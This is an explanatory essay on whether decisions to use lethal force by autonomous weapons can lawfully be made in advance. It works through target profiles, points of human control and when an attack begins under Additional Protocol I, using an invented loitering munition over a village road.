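# Pre-programmed decisions to use lethal force and the law of targeting

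## What does it mean to program a decision to use force in advance?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Examples include naval mines, the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, and some drones. People still decide what such a weapon will strike, but they do so in advance, by writing its code, choosing the data that train its software, or setting its parameters before launch. This work makes up the programming stage, which may end minutes or years before the weapon fires.

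International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is too great for what the attack would gain. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether people can meet these duties through decisions made at the programming stage, or whether someone must also judge at or near the moment of force. Much depends on what the earlier decision fixed, so it helps to look first at how the weapons work.

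The broad definition above closely follows the wording of the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which also counts weapons that their operators can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it among governments, campaign groups and scholars. They point out the drawback that it includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radars, all of which armies have had for decades. Some have preferred a stricter definition. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the definition. Lundgren and Wood think the broad view is too loose for most purposes but useful for basic questions about control.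 Whether a decision to use force can be made in advance is surely one of those questions, since it arises for a landmine with a spring and a pressure plate as much as for a weapon that uses artificial intelligence.

Diplomats at the UN argued for years over how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In September, 128 states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which negotiated the definition, had provisionally accepted in its *Rolling text* (2025) that a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. On that reading, a weapon that people have carefully programmed can still be autonomous.

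### From sensor reading to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL worldwide, describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Once activated, the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. A processor, or in simple weapons a mechanical part, compares the readings with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers the weapon. If a reading matches the profile and its source is within the area and period that people have allowed, the weapon releases force. Otherwise it keeps taking readings until one matches or its time runs out.

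Richard Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process" in *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for the British group Article 36 (which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews). The permitted area and period form what he calls an "envelope". In symbols, the weapon strikes when

r ∈ P, x ∈ A and t ∈ T,

where ∈ means "belongs to", r is the sensor reading, P the set of readings that fit the profile, x the place the reading comes from, A the permitted area, t the time and T the permitted period. People fix P, A and T beforehand. The values of r, x and t come from the battlefield afterwards, and nobody has to look at them before force follows.

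P rarely matches the set of things that people meant to hit. Designers have a type of object in mind, such as an armoured vehicle, and must find a measurable trait to stand in for it. "The target profile is always only an approximation of intent," Moyes writes. Some approximations are much rougher than others. A weapon that responds to the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship will respond to very little else, while one that responds to the heat of vehicle engines will strike any delivery vans nearby as well as tanks.

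The crudest case is a mine that explodes on contact. In the anti-personnel mines that Moyes describes, the sensor is a plate resting on a spring, and the entire profile is "weight greater than 10kg", which fits a child or a goat as well as a soldier. An anti-vehicle mine can work in the same way with a threshold of around 150 kilograms, which excludes nearly everyone on foot but includes a farmer on a tractor. The permitted area is wherever someone laid the mine, and the permitted period lasts as long as the mechanism works, unless the maker built in a device to disarm it.

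A warship's close-in defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, uses radar to detect threats and has only seconds to respond. Its target profile is a fast object on course for the ship, which describes how the object behaves more than what it is. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, follows much the same steps. According to the reference entry *Warfare* (2026), its radar first finds an object, and the system then checks features such as direction and speed to establish whether the object is a viable target. Operators can intervene in both systems, but no person can monitor and react as fast as the machine.

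Munitions that home on radar emissions carry a receiver, and their target profile is a type of signal defined by its frequencies and pulse patterns. A well-chosen profile can pick out military radars fairly reliably, but it contains no information about who is standing beside the antenna. How the crew uses the munition also matters. If a pilot has already found a particular radar and the missile merely locks on to it, that function alone does not make the missile an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. If the crew instead sends a munition to circle over an area until a radar switches on, nobody has chosen which radar it will hit.

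The target profile of a camera-guided drone that recognises vehicles is hard to write down. Engineers train the drone's image-recognition software on many pictures of, say, tanks. In flight, the software scores how closely each object in view resembles a tank, and the drone attacks when a score passes a threshold. The engineers choose the pictures and the threshold, but they do not list the features the software uses to recognise a tank. Such trained criteria raise problems that written ones do not.

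Armed forces have so far kept the use of most autonomous weapons limited. By the ICRC's account, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the exception, and their effects were bad enough that many states banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening and gives the example of loitering munitions, which are small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it.

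### Three things that "pre-programmed" can mean

Sometimes people program a weapon to hit one known target. For example, staff officers conclude from photographs that a building is an enemy headquarters and enter its coordinates into a cruise missile. The missile may then steer itself for an hour, correcting for wind and terrain, but it does not choose the target. Moyes describes this as applying force to a "where and when", meaning that a person has judged that the intended target is at a certain place at a certain time. Ukrainian military doctrine has a similar category. As Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) quotes it, an unmanned system may perform its tasks autonomously, remotely, or "in accordance with a pre-set plan of actions".

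People can also fix a class of targets, such as any tank of a certain model or any radar with a certain signal. Moyes calls this applying force to a "what". The mine, the ship's gun, the circling radar-homing munition and the camera-guided drone all work this way. Someone has judged that objects of this kind are lawful to attack, but no one has judged the particular object the weapon ends up hitting, because no one knows at activation which object that will be. The ICRC emphasizes that users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific person or object that sets off a strike, and will probably not know when or where the strike will come or who else it will affect.

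The most ambitious version is a fixed rule for weighing harms. If the weapon's software could estimate the civilian harm a strike would cause, programmers could add a fourth condition to the three above, such as H ≤ h, where H is the estimated harm and h is the most harm they would accept for a target of that value. They might set a high h for a missile launcher and an h of zero for a supply truck.

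Diplomats have usually discussed something simpler than that. Moyes gives the form as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z", where y and z stand for things such as an ambulance or a group of civilians. This is a veto, because it blocks the strike whatever the target is worth. Nothing is weighed, although someone had to decide beforehand which things should block a strike and how near is too near. Delegates have mostly raised the idea as a way future weapons might spare civilians. Moyes is wary of it because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected patterns protects only what is on the list. In practice, he argues, the burden would shift to civilians to make themselves recognisable to a sensor.

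The question of whether judgement about force can be exercised in advance arises only with a fixed class of targets or a fixed weighing rule. With a known target, a person has already considered and chosen the specific thing to attack, and the programming only carries out that choice. The choice can become outdated if a headquarters moves out and a school moves in while the missile is in the air, or during the days between planning and launch. But a shell or an ordinary bomb has the same weakness on a smaller scale, and the person who aimed it at least knew what they were aiming at. When people program a class, the individual target has not yet been chosen at activation, and when they program a weighing rule, nobody has yet judged how much civilian harm is acceptable in the particular case. These decisions must be made later, and a human need not be involved at that point.

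### The rules that the decision has to satisfy

The main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States, never became parties but accept many of its rules as customary law. Most of the targeting rules apply to each "attack", which Article 49(1) defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers dispute when an attack begins and ends if it involves an autonomous weapon.

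Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) allows attacks only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a hotel becomes one only through its use, such as when troops sleep there.

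The proportionality rule (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, even if the result turns out better or worse.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that they would be striking something other than a military objective, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

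Programming a weapon to attack a class of targets mainly raises problems under the rule of distinction, because someone has decided in advance that whatever fits the profile will be a military objective when the weapon finds it. Programming a rule for weighing civilian harm against military advantage mainly raises problems under proportionality. Both fit awkwardly with the duty to take precautions, because the duty to call off an attack seems to assume that someone can still notice that circumstances have changed.

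### An example: a munition over a road

Arguments about these rules are easier to test against a concrete case. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, presents hypothetical scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and leaves the legal conclusions to the officials and lawyers who work through them. The following case is also invented and corresponds to no real weapon or operation.

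An army expects the enemy to move air-defence vehicles up a road before dawn to protect a river crossing. Its loitering munition can recognise one type of these vehicles, a tracked launcher with a search radar on its roof. Engineers at the manufacturer built the target profile two years earlier. The profile requires both a matching radar signal and a matching outline in the munition's thermal camera, so neither a lorry nor a parked launcher with its radar off fits it.

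An officer at brigade headquarters selects that profile and sets the remaining limits. The permitted area is a ten-kilometre stretch of the road and 200 metres of ground on either side. The permitted period is one hour from launch at 05:00. The munition has one warhead, so it can strike only once. If the hour passes without a match, it flies to an empty field and disarms itself. The officer can recall it by radio before then, unless the enemy jams the link.

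The road runs through a village. Intelligence reports from the previous evening suggest that most but not all of the inhabitants have left, and that a few civilian cars still use the road at night. At 05:41 the munition passes over a vehicle that fits the profile, close to the first houses.

The officer and the engineers have fixed only a class of targets. If the engineers had added an instruction to hold off whenever the camera detects a person within 50 metres of the launcher, the munition would also have a veto of the kind Moyes describes. If they had made that distance shorter for more valuable targets, it would have a crude rule for weighing harms.

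## At which points in a weapon's life do people decide about force, and what does each decision fix?

By the time the loitering munition passes over the vehicle at 05:41, many people besides the officer and the engineers have shaped what it will do. Officials asked for such a weapon, testers passed it, and senior commanders wrote the rules that let a brigade use it. Each acted at a touch point, a point in a weapon's life when a human decision shapes how it will use force. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six: political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use. The list follows a "sunrise slide" by the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill.

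The fourth item lumps together people of very different rank, and the fifth covers both switching a weapon on and watching it afterwards. Splitting those two gives eight touch points. For the invented munition over the road, they might look like this:

| Touch point | Who decides, and when | What they know | What they fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction and requirements | Ministers and procurement officials, five years before | The kind of war they expect and the enemy's equipment | The munition must find radar launchers, even when the enemy jams its radio | Every target, place and date |
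| Design, data and code | The manufacturer's engineers, two years before | Recordings of the launcher's radar and thermal images of its hull | The target profile: signal and outline must both match | Where anyone will use it and who will be nearby |
| Testing | Test staff and legal reviewers, one year before | How the munition behaved on a range | The uses for which the army approves it | Its behaviour in conditions nobody tried |
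| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders and their lawyers, weeks before | The campaign and its political limits | Launchers are permitted targets, and a brigade may approve a launch | Whether to use the munition on this road |
| Mission planning | The brigade officer, the evening before | The expected route, and reports that most villagers have left | Ten kilometres of road, 200 metres on either side, one hour | Which launcher, where on the road, and who is beside it |
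| Activation | The officer, at 05:00 | Whatever news arrived overnight | The munition will strike the first match unless someone recalls it | The same as at the planning stage |
| Supervision | The officer, until the strike or 06:00 | What the radio link shows, if it works | Whether the mission continues | Little, once the munition dives |
| Review | Investigators and staff, days later | Recorded data and pictures of the wreck | Changes to the profile, the limits or the training | Whether anyone acts on them before the next launch |

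### Decisions made before anyone knows the battlefield

At the stage of political direction, a state decides whether to have such weapons at all. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, describes the Pentagon's rules on autonomy as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" programmed to make targeting "decisions". The officials who then write the technical requirements can decide more than they realize. If they ask for a munition that still works under jamming, they accept that on some missions nobody will be able to call it off. The officer who receives it years later can decline to launch it but cannot undo that choice.

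There may be good reasons to decide about force in advance. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists several situations in which real-time supervision may not work: the enemy or the weather cuts communications, an incoming missile leaves too little time, there are more systems than people to watch them, or the information is too complex to follow. Boardman and McNeish think that control exercised beforehand may then be the only feasible kind. But people must then work out in advance the moral and legal contingencies that a supervisor would otherwise handle as they arose.

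Engineers have the most detailed say over what counts as a target. They choose the learning method, collect and clean the data, and design the screen that an operator will see. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, warns that unrepresentative data may make a weapon misidentify targets systematically. If lawyers are absent at this stage, she adds in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the Just Security summary of her three-part series, technical choices end up settling questions of legal compliance. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she points out that an operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5 per cent chance it is not.

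The engineers in the example can spend months on the launcher's thermal outline and test it on thousands of images, but they do not know that there will be a village beside the road. If the outline is too loose, every munition the army buys will have the same flaw.

Testers and legal reviewers then decide which uses to approve. *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph (Deveraux 2026), says the US directive requires proof that a weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. That standard is demanding, and Trabucco doubts that any testing regime could predict every outcome. Approval also tends to be general. Testers may find the munition suitable for roads in open country, but someone else will have to judge whether a road with a half-empty village on it still qualifies.

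### Decisions made for a particular operation

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where and against what they may use their weapons. They also set who may approve a launch. Deveraux would let the level of command that gives approval vary with the weapon. A joint task force or a division might hold the authority for the most controversial systems, such as those sent deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could approve the launch of less controversial ones. He warns against reserving this authority for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon.

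Deveraux is also wary of broad restrictions on targets. A defence ministry could allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are easy to tell apart from civilian objects, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. The munition in the example would meet even that restriction, because its target is a tracked air-defence system. Deveraux thinks such a rule would make the weapons much less useful, and prefers to forbid certain actions and let commanders judge the rest in context. He proposes a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may strike in each phase of the operation.

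The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written jointly with the government's advisers on international law, cites the campaign group Article 36 on why these limits matter. The group warns that the risk to civilians grows, and human control over the consequences shrinks, when a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses a broader target profile, or works among more people and objects that might match the profile.

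A little arithmetic shows how decisions by different people combine. Suppose that n civilian vehicles enter the permitted area during the permitted period, and that each has a probability q of fitting the profile. The expected number of false matches is

n × q.

The engineers largely determine q, while the officer influences n by choosing the road and the hour. With 40 cars and a q of one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.004. If traffic is steady, the officer can halve that number by halving the hour, but cannot change q and has to trust the people who measured it. The calculation leaves out bystanders next to a real launcher, who are the main worry at 05:41.

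Planning removes most of the difficulty in the extreme case where the weapon is confined to an area that is entirely a military objective. Deveraux quotes a 2018 example from the US delegation, in which a weapon is confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Using the weapon there resembles shelling the complex with artillery, so it matters less which object the weapon selects. The officer's stretch of road contains houses and civilian cars, so confining a weapon to it does not have the same effect.

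The Advisory Council on International Affairs holds that the definitive decision to use force moves from the moment just before the strike back to activation, since nobody has to act after that. The commander who makes this decision has to know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors and whether its settings leave room for false targets. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux cites, also thinks a decision at activation can meet the US standard of appropriate human judgement, if the weapon's use is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to carry out a lawful attack. The officer has made such a decision but still could not say which vehicle the munition will hit.

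### Decisions made after launch

In her third article, Trabucco describes the operators' role as guiding, observing and terminating, which means they can approve updates, watch what the weapon does and stop it. She thinks that in some ways they have the least control of anyone in the chain, partly because machines move fast and human attention wanders. Earlier decisions have also narrowed their options. At 05:41 the officer can recall the munition or let it carry on. The officer can tell it to follow the launcher for another 500 metres, until the houses are behind it, only if the engineers built in that command. The UN experts did not insist that someone must always be able to step in. They noted in their report that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation "to the extent possible or feasible".

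Reviewing an attack cannot help the people it has already harmed, but it can change the next attack. Deveraux recommends compulsory investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation. The Advisory Council on International Affairs wants command centres to learn what each attack achieved, and suggests that weapons record data so that investigators can trace failures. If the recordings show that the munition mistook a damaged launcher for a working one, engineers can revise the profile. Boardman and McNeish describe the life of such a system as a continuous cycle, in which the review of one mission informs the design for the next.

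### How the main schemes divide the work

Scholars, officials and engineers have drawn this sequence in different ways, and their choices affect how much control they find in it.

The Dutch scheme of 2015 separates two loops. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and engages a target. The wider loop covers the whole targeting process, including setting objectives, choosing weapons and considering the effects on civilians. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars, has no human in the narrow loop after launch. But people have already chosen the type of target, the area and the time, so on the Dutch view they remain in the wider loop, where they "play a crucial role".

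Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this approach "overly permissive". They think it helps little with dynamic targeting, where forces deal with targets that emerge during an operation, and is problematic where civilians are present. They are also sceptical of any single formula for all weapons and all uses. The criticism is fair to the extent that even a sound plan cannot cover facts that emerge later. But the Advisory Council on International Affairs does require informed, conscious decisions, sufficient knowledge of the target, the weapon and the context, and proper testing and training. There is no meaningful control when an operator merely presses a button when it lights up, or when people can no longer predict how a weapon will behave. The council does not require perfect, real-time awareness of the target, which it says attackers have lacked since the invention of the catapult.

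Britain's 2018 paper on "human machine touchpoints" covers weapon development as well as targeting, so it starts well before the Dutch loop. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a touch-point diagram from the UN talks. It has six stages at its centre, examples of activities around them, and an outer layer of outside influences such as regulation and technical standards. The diagram is meant to show that many people contribute to control, in different ways and at different times.

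Article 36 criticised a later British paper on the human role in autonomous warfare for putting too much weight on the early stages, and asked for more attention to control during operations. The group's director, Moyes, gives a more favourable account of Britain's wider position. *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020) finds in British statements the view that people can exert control by limiting target profiles, duration, location and the number of times a system may apply force. Most of those limits are set during mission planning. Article 36 later complained, in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, that a subsequent policy did not mention duration, area or the need to understand target profiles.

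The ICRC uses three stages: development, activation and operation. ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records broad agreement among government experts that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over the use of force. The three-stage list puts the ministry and the engineers in the same stage, but it shows clearly the central difficulty that an autonomous weapon may involve no human decision during operation. Anyone who defends its use has to show that the first two stages make up for that.

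*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts control measures by what they act on. Some limit the weapon itself, through its target types, its area and time of operation, or a means of switching it off. Others structure the environment, for example by keeping civilians away while the weapon operates. A third group lets people supervise and intervene. The report concludes that a combination is necessary, and that users must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in an attack. A list of stages can easily miss the second kind of measure. The officer could post soldiers to stop civilian traffic on the road, which would reduce the danger without changing the weapon's software.

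*A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper from the standards association of the engineering body IEEE, offers a more detailed way to identify the technical considerations that legal compliance requires and to determine who is responsible across a system's entire life. Trabucco instead divides decisions among developers, commanders and operators. This usefully links each gap in knowledge to a particular group: developers do not know the battlefield, commanders rarely know in full how the system will perform, and operators may have no time. Hughes's doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), divides control into four layers, which are political, procurement, technical and tactical. He argues that machines cannot make the qualitative judgements that several legal rules require, so people in those layers must make the key decisions.

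The Dutch council and Deveraux use the breadth of the process mainly to show that humans are still in control. Boulanin and colleagues focus more on what a user needs in a specific attack. A munition could satisfy the first approach and fail the second, for example if everyone followed procedure but the officer knew little about who was still living in the village.

### Time to think and knowledge of the circumstances

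Early decisions allow more deliberation. Engineers can consult lawyers, repeat a test and discard a bad profile, and any care they take benefits every later mission. People who decide later can draw on facts about the specific place and time of an attack, but they have less time and fewer options. Article 36's *statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons* (2019) refers to a similar contrast between "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, and "control in use".

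A NATO research team has divided human control into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Nobody in the example's chain scores highly on all six. The engineers have time, understand the system and can change its behaviour, but they have no knowledge of the situation. The officer planning the mission has some of each. At 05:41, with a working link, the same officer may have the best view of the situation but perhaps ten seconds to use it.

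Later decisions are not always better informed. If the enemy jams the link, the last human decision is the launch, 41 minutes before the strike. The reports about the village are perhaps ten hours old, and the target profile is two years old.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the facts change. A launcher of that type looks and radiates much as it did two years ago, unless the enemy has modified it, so an old judgement about its appearance may still be good. But whether a family is back in the first house can change in minutes. It makes sense to judge slow-changing facts early, when there is time to get them right, and fast-changing ones as late as possible. If no late decision is possible, the remaining option is to choose a place and time where the fast-changing facts are unlikely to matter, such as an empty stretch of desert or open sea.

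### A long list with a decision missing

Critics can object that a list of eight touch points suggests a lot of human judgement, when possibly none of them concerns the strike in question. The engineers decided about launchers in general and the officer decided about a road and an hour, but nobody decided to hit this launcher beside these houses. When many people contribute, each can also assume that someone else has dealt with the difficult decisions.

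This objection applies especially to Deveraux's proposal. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop as everything that people consider in designing and using a weapon, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". By that definition, a buried landmine is under human control because someone designed it and someone chose where to put it. Since every weapon would meet this standard, it doesn't help people decide which weapons to use. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* likewise warns that agency spread across many places and systems raises basic legal and ethical difficulties and shouldn't be treated as a straightforward problem to solve.

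Trabucco replies that attention to the final moment overlooks earlier chances to prevent harm. In her article for the Modern War Institute, she imagines a drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle about to enter a residential area. It requests permission to strike, but the operator is still deliberating as the chance to strike runs out, and the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Asking only whether the operator had control would miss the developers who built a system able to act without an answer, and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. She argues that someone could have exercised more judgement at each of these stages, though she does not claim that the stages together necessarily amount to meaningful control.

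There are several such points for the munition over the road. The engineers could have programmed it to hold off when a person is near. The officer could require a working link or exclude the village from the permitted area. Excluding the village would sacrifice little if the launcher has to drive on to the river anyway. It would also be a judgement about striking close to those houses, made in advance by someone who knew where they were.

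The list is useful for finding gaps, as long as nobody takes its length as proof that there are none. One way to check is to start from the strike and ask who last considered each fact that affects whether it is lawful, and when. The engineers considered the type of vehicle two years earlier, and the officer considered the enemy's use of the road that morning. The last person to consider the people in the first houses was whoever wrote the previous evening's report, which covered only the village as a whole.

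## When does an attack begin, and whose decision does the law regulate?

The officer in the example launched the munition at 05:00 and did nothing more before it found the launcher at 05:41. If the attack began at 05:00, the officer judged it at the right moment, using the information available by then. If it began at 05:41, perhaps nobody did. Much of the dispute over pre-programmed force is about which of these times counts as the start of the attack.

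Additional Protocol I leaves room for the dispute. Article 49(1) covers both offensive and defensive violence but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. Article 57(2)(a) places the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify their rank or profession. These gaps matter more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle, because hours can pass between the last human act and the strike. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) points out that each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. Article 57(1) requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations, so the officer had obligations at 05:00 even if the attack began later.

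### Programming, activation or engagement

In a SIPRI report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) raise the possibility that an attack could begin as early as the programming stage, when people set the targeting parameters. The legal duties would then fall on engineers. But whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time, and the engineers finished their work two years before the launch. The army might also have bought the munition and never used it, and it is hard to see unused software as an act of violence against anyone.

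If the attack begins at activation, the duties fall on someone who knows the enemy, the place and the hour. The officer still cannot verify at 05:00 what the munition will detect at 05:41, but can predict what it is likely to find on that road and who is likely to be nearby.

If an attack begins only when the weapon engages a target, the information is current, but perhaps only the weapon has it. This late start suits the users of autonomous weapons if software may make the legal assessment, because they can leave much of it until after launch. But it rules these weapons out if only people may make the assessment, because no person is assessing anything at that moment. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a similar finding by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who attributes much of the disagreement over autonomy to different ideas of what an attack covers.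 Kwik finds that the law essentially precludes autonomous systems on the narrowest idea, which treats each firing as an attack.

An attack might also begin between launch and strike. Bruun and colleagues put the earliest arguable start at the moment when an activated weapon begins comparing sensor readings with its profile. For the munition, that might be 05:10, when it reaches the road. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest asking when a person or object becomes directly endangered. This test doesn't settle much, because drivers on the road are in some danger as soon as the munition starts searching, and the launcher's crew are in far more danger once it has selected their vehicle.

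The US government told the GGE in 2019 that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all", and that a single firing might be only part of an attack. Bruun and colleagues report that some of the 27 legal experts at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in 2022 took nearly the opposite view, that "every shot is an attack".

### One attack or several

Suppose the officer in the example launches six of these single-warhead munitions along the same road. Five destroy launchers in open country and harm no civilians. The sixth destroys a launcher beside the houses and kills a family. If the six strikes are one attack, the officer could weigh the deaths against the value of destroying all six launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the deaths are weighed against the value of destroying only one launcher, and that strike is much more likely to be unlawful.

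Several states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that the military advantage must come from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits. Someone who sends munitions against several enemy radars may assess each strike's advantage as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air-defence system, but that attack must be a finite event and the strikes must belong together. Strikes on six launchers guarding one river crossing might qualify, while strikes on six launchers that happened to use the same road in the same hour would not.

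Article 51(5)(a) also forbids armed forces to bombard separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether this rule also prohibits programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets on one mission, or whether this is allowed if the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective. They leave the question for states to answer.

### The ICRC's answer: every possible strike

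In the 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC says that an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, even if it uses several strikes at once. The ICRC holds that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon, mainly because people must make the legal assessments and, by definition, can only do so before the weapon starts to work without them.

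The user must therefore assess "any and all possible strikes" in advance, whoever or whatever might trigger them, across the whole area and for the whole period of operation. The assessment must include all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. In the notation used earlier for the target profile P, the permitted area A and the permitted period T, the user must be satisfied that

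for every foreseeable combination of r ∈ P, x ∈ A and t ∈ T, a strike would be lawful.

This test is demanding. The permitted area covers about four square kilometres and includes a village. A launcher could easily stop beside the first houses, so the officer must decide at 05:00 whether a strike there would be lawful. If it would not, the launch fails the test, even if the munition later finds a launcher in an empty field. The officer can pass the test by removing the village from the permitted area. The ICRC expects the test to work this way, and says users can make such an assessment only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

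If attacks are dated retroactively like this, nobody can say at 05:00 how many have begun, because the number depends on what the weapon engages later. If the munition finds nothing and disarms itself in its field, then on the ICRC's definition no attack took place, although the officer had to assess one. These results are odd, but they do not weaken the practical instruction to the officer to make the assessment before launch.

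### The mine-laying precedent

The ICRC supports its answer with Amended Protocol II to the CCW, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps. A mine can lie in the ground for months before anyone sets it off, which raises much the same problem of timing. The protocol applies several of the duties that normally govern attacks when the mine is laid. Article 3(8) prohibits placing mines that are not directed at a military objective, or placing them where the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Article 3(11) requires effective advance warning of any emplacement that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

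The precedent shows that states can require people to judge distinction and proportionality before they know who or what will trigger a weapon. It is weaker evidence of what "attack" means in Article 49, since states may have written a special rule for mines because the general rule did not clearly cover them. Diego Mauri, whom Sari also cites, draws on Article 49 and the official commentary's treatment of mine-laying to conclude instead that an attack takes place when a weapon releases force against a selected target.

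Mines are also an easier case in one respect, because a soldier who lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode, while the officer knows only that the munition will strike somewhere along ten kilometres of road. Sari objects to treating the two alike because a loitering munition such as the Harpy searches for a target, whereas a mine stays where it was laid until someone sets it off. That difference makes the officer's prediction harder, but it doesn't explain why the duty to predict should start later.

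The later history of mines gives less support for relying on a judgement made at the start. Amended Protocol II also required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live, but most states still thought this inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997.

### Is this stricter than the standard for a gunner?

Read literally, the ICRC's test is stricter than the standard for other weapons because it requires users to "ensure" that every possible strike will comply with the law. In the 1970s, the drafters of Additional Protocol I considered and rejected similar wording for target verification. Sari recounts that the British delegate thought "shall ensure" implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference instead required attackers to do everything feasible. An attacker who does so and is still wrong about the target has not breached that duty.

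States also seem to agree that attackers need not be certain that a target is lawful, according to Bruun and colleagues, but they have not agreed how much doubt is acceptable. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. It would be strange to demand near-perfection from the user of an autonomous weapon while holding a gunner in the same army to one of these standards.

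The ICRC's paper also allows a milder reading. It limits the assessment to reasonably foreseeable changes, and elsewhere calls for users to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. On this reading, each possible strike has to meet the ordinary standard, and the user simply has more strikes to consider.

It matters that the standard applies to each strike and not to the total. Suppose a gunner fires 50 times, checking each target, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

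1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 per cent. An autonomous system that makes 50 strikes with the same error rate has the same chance of at least one mistake. A test that prohibited the system because of the total, while allowing the gunner to continue, would treat equal risks differently.

Judging each strike separately also stops users from averaging risks. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the munition will meet the launcher in open country and a 5 per cent chance that it will do so beside the houses. Under the ICRC's test, the officer cannot accept the launch on the grounds that it will probably turn out well, just as a gunner who sees a launcher beside the houses cannot fire on the grounds that launchers are usually somewhere else.

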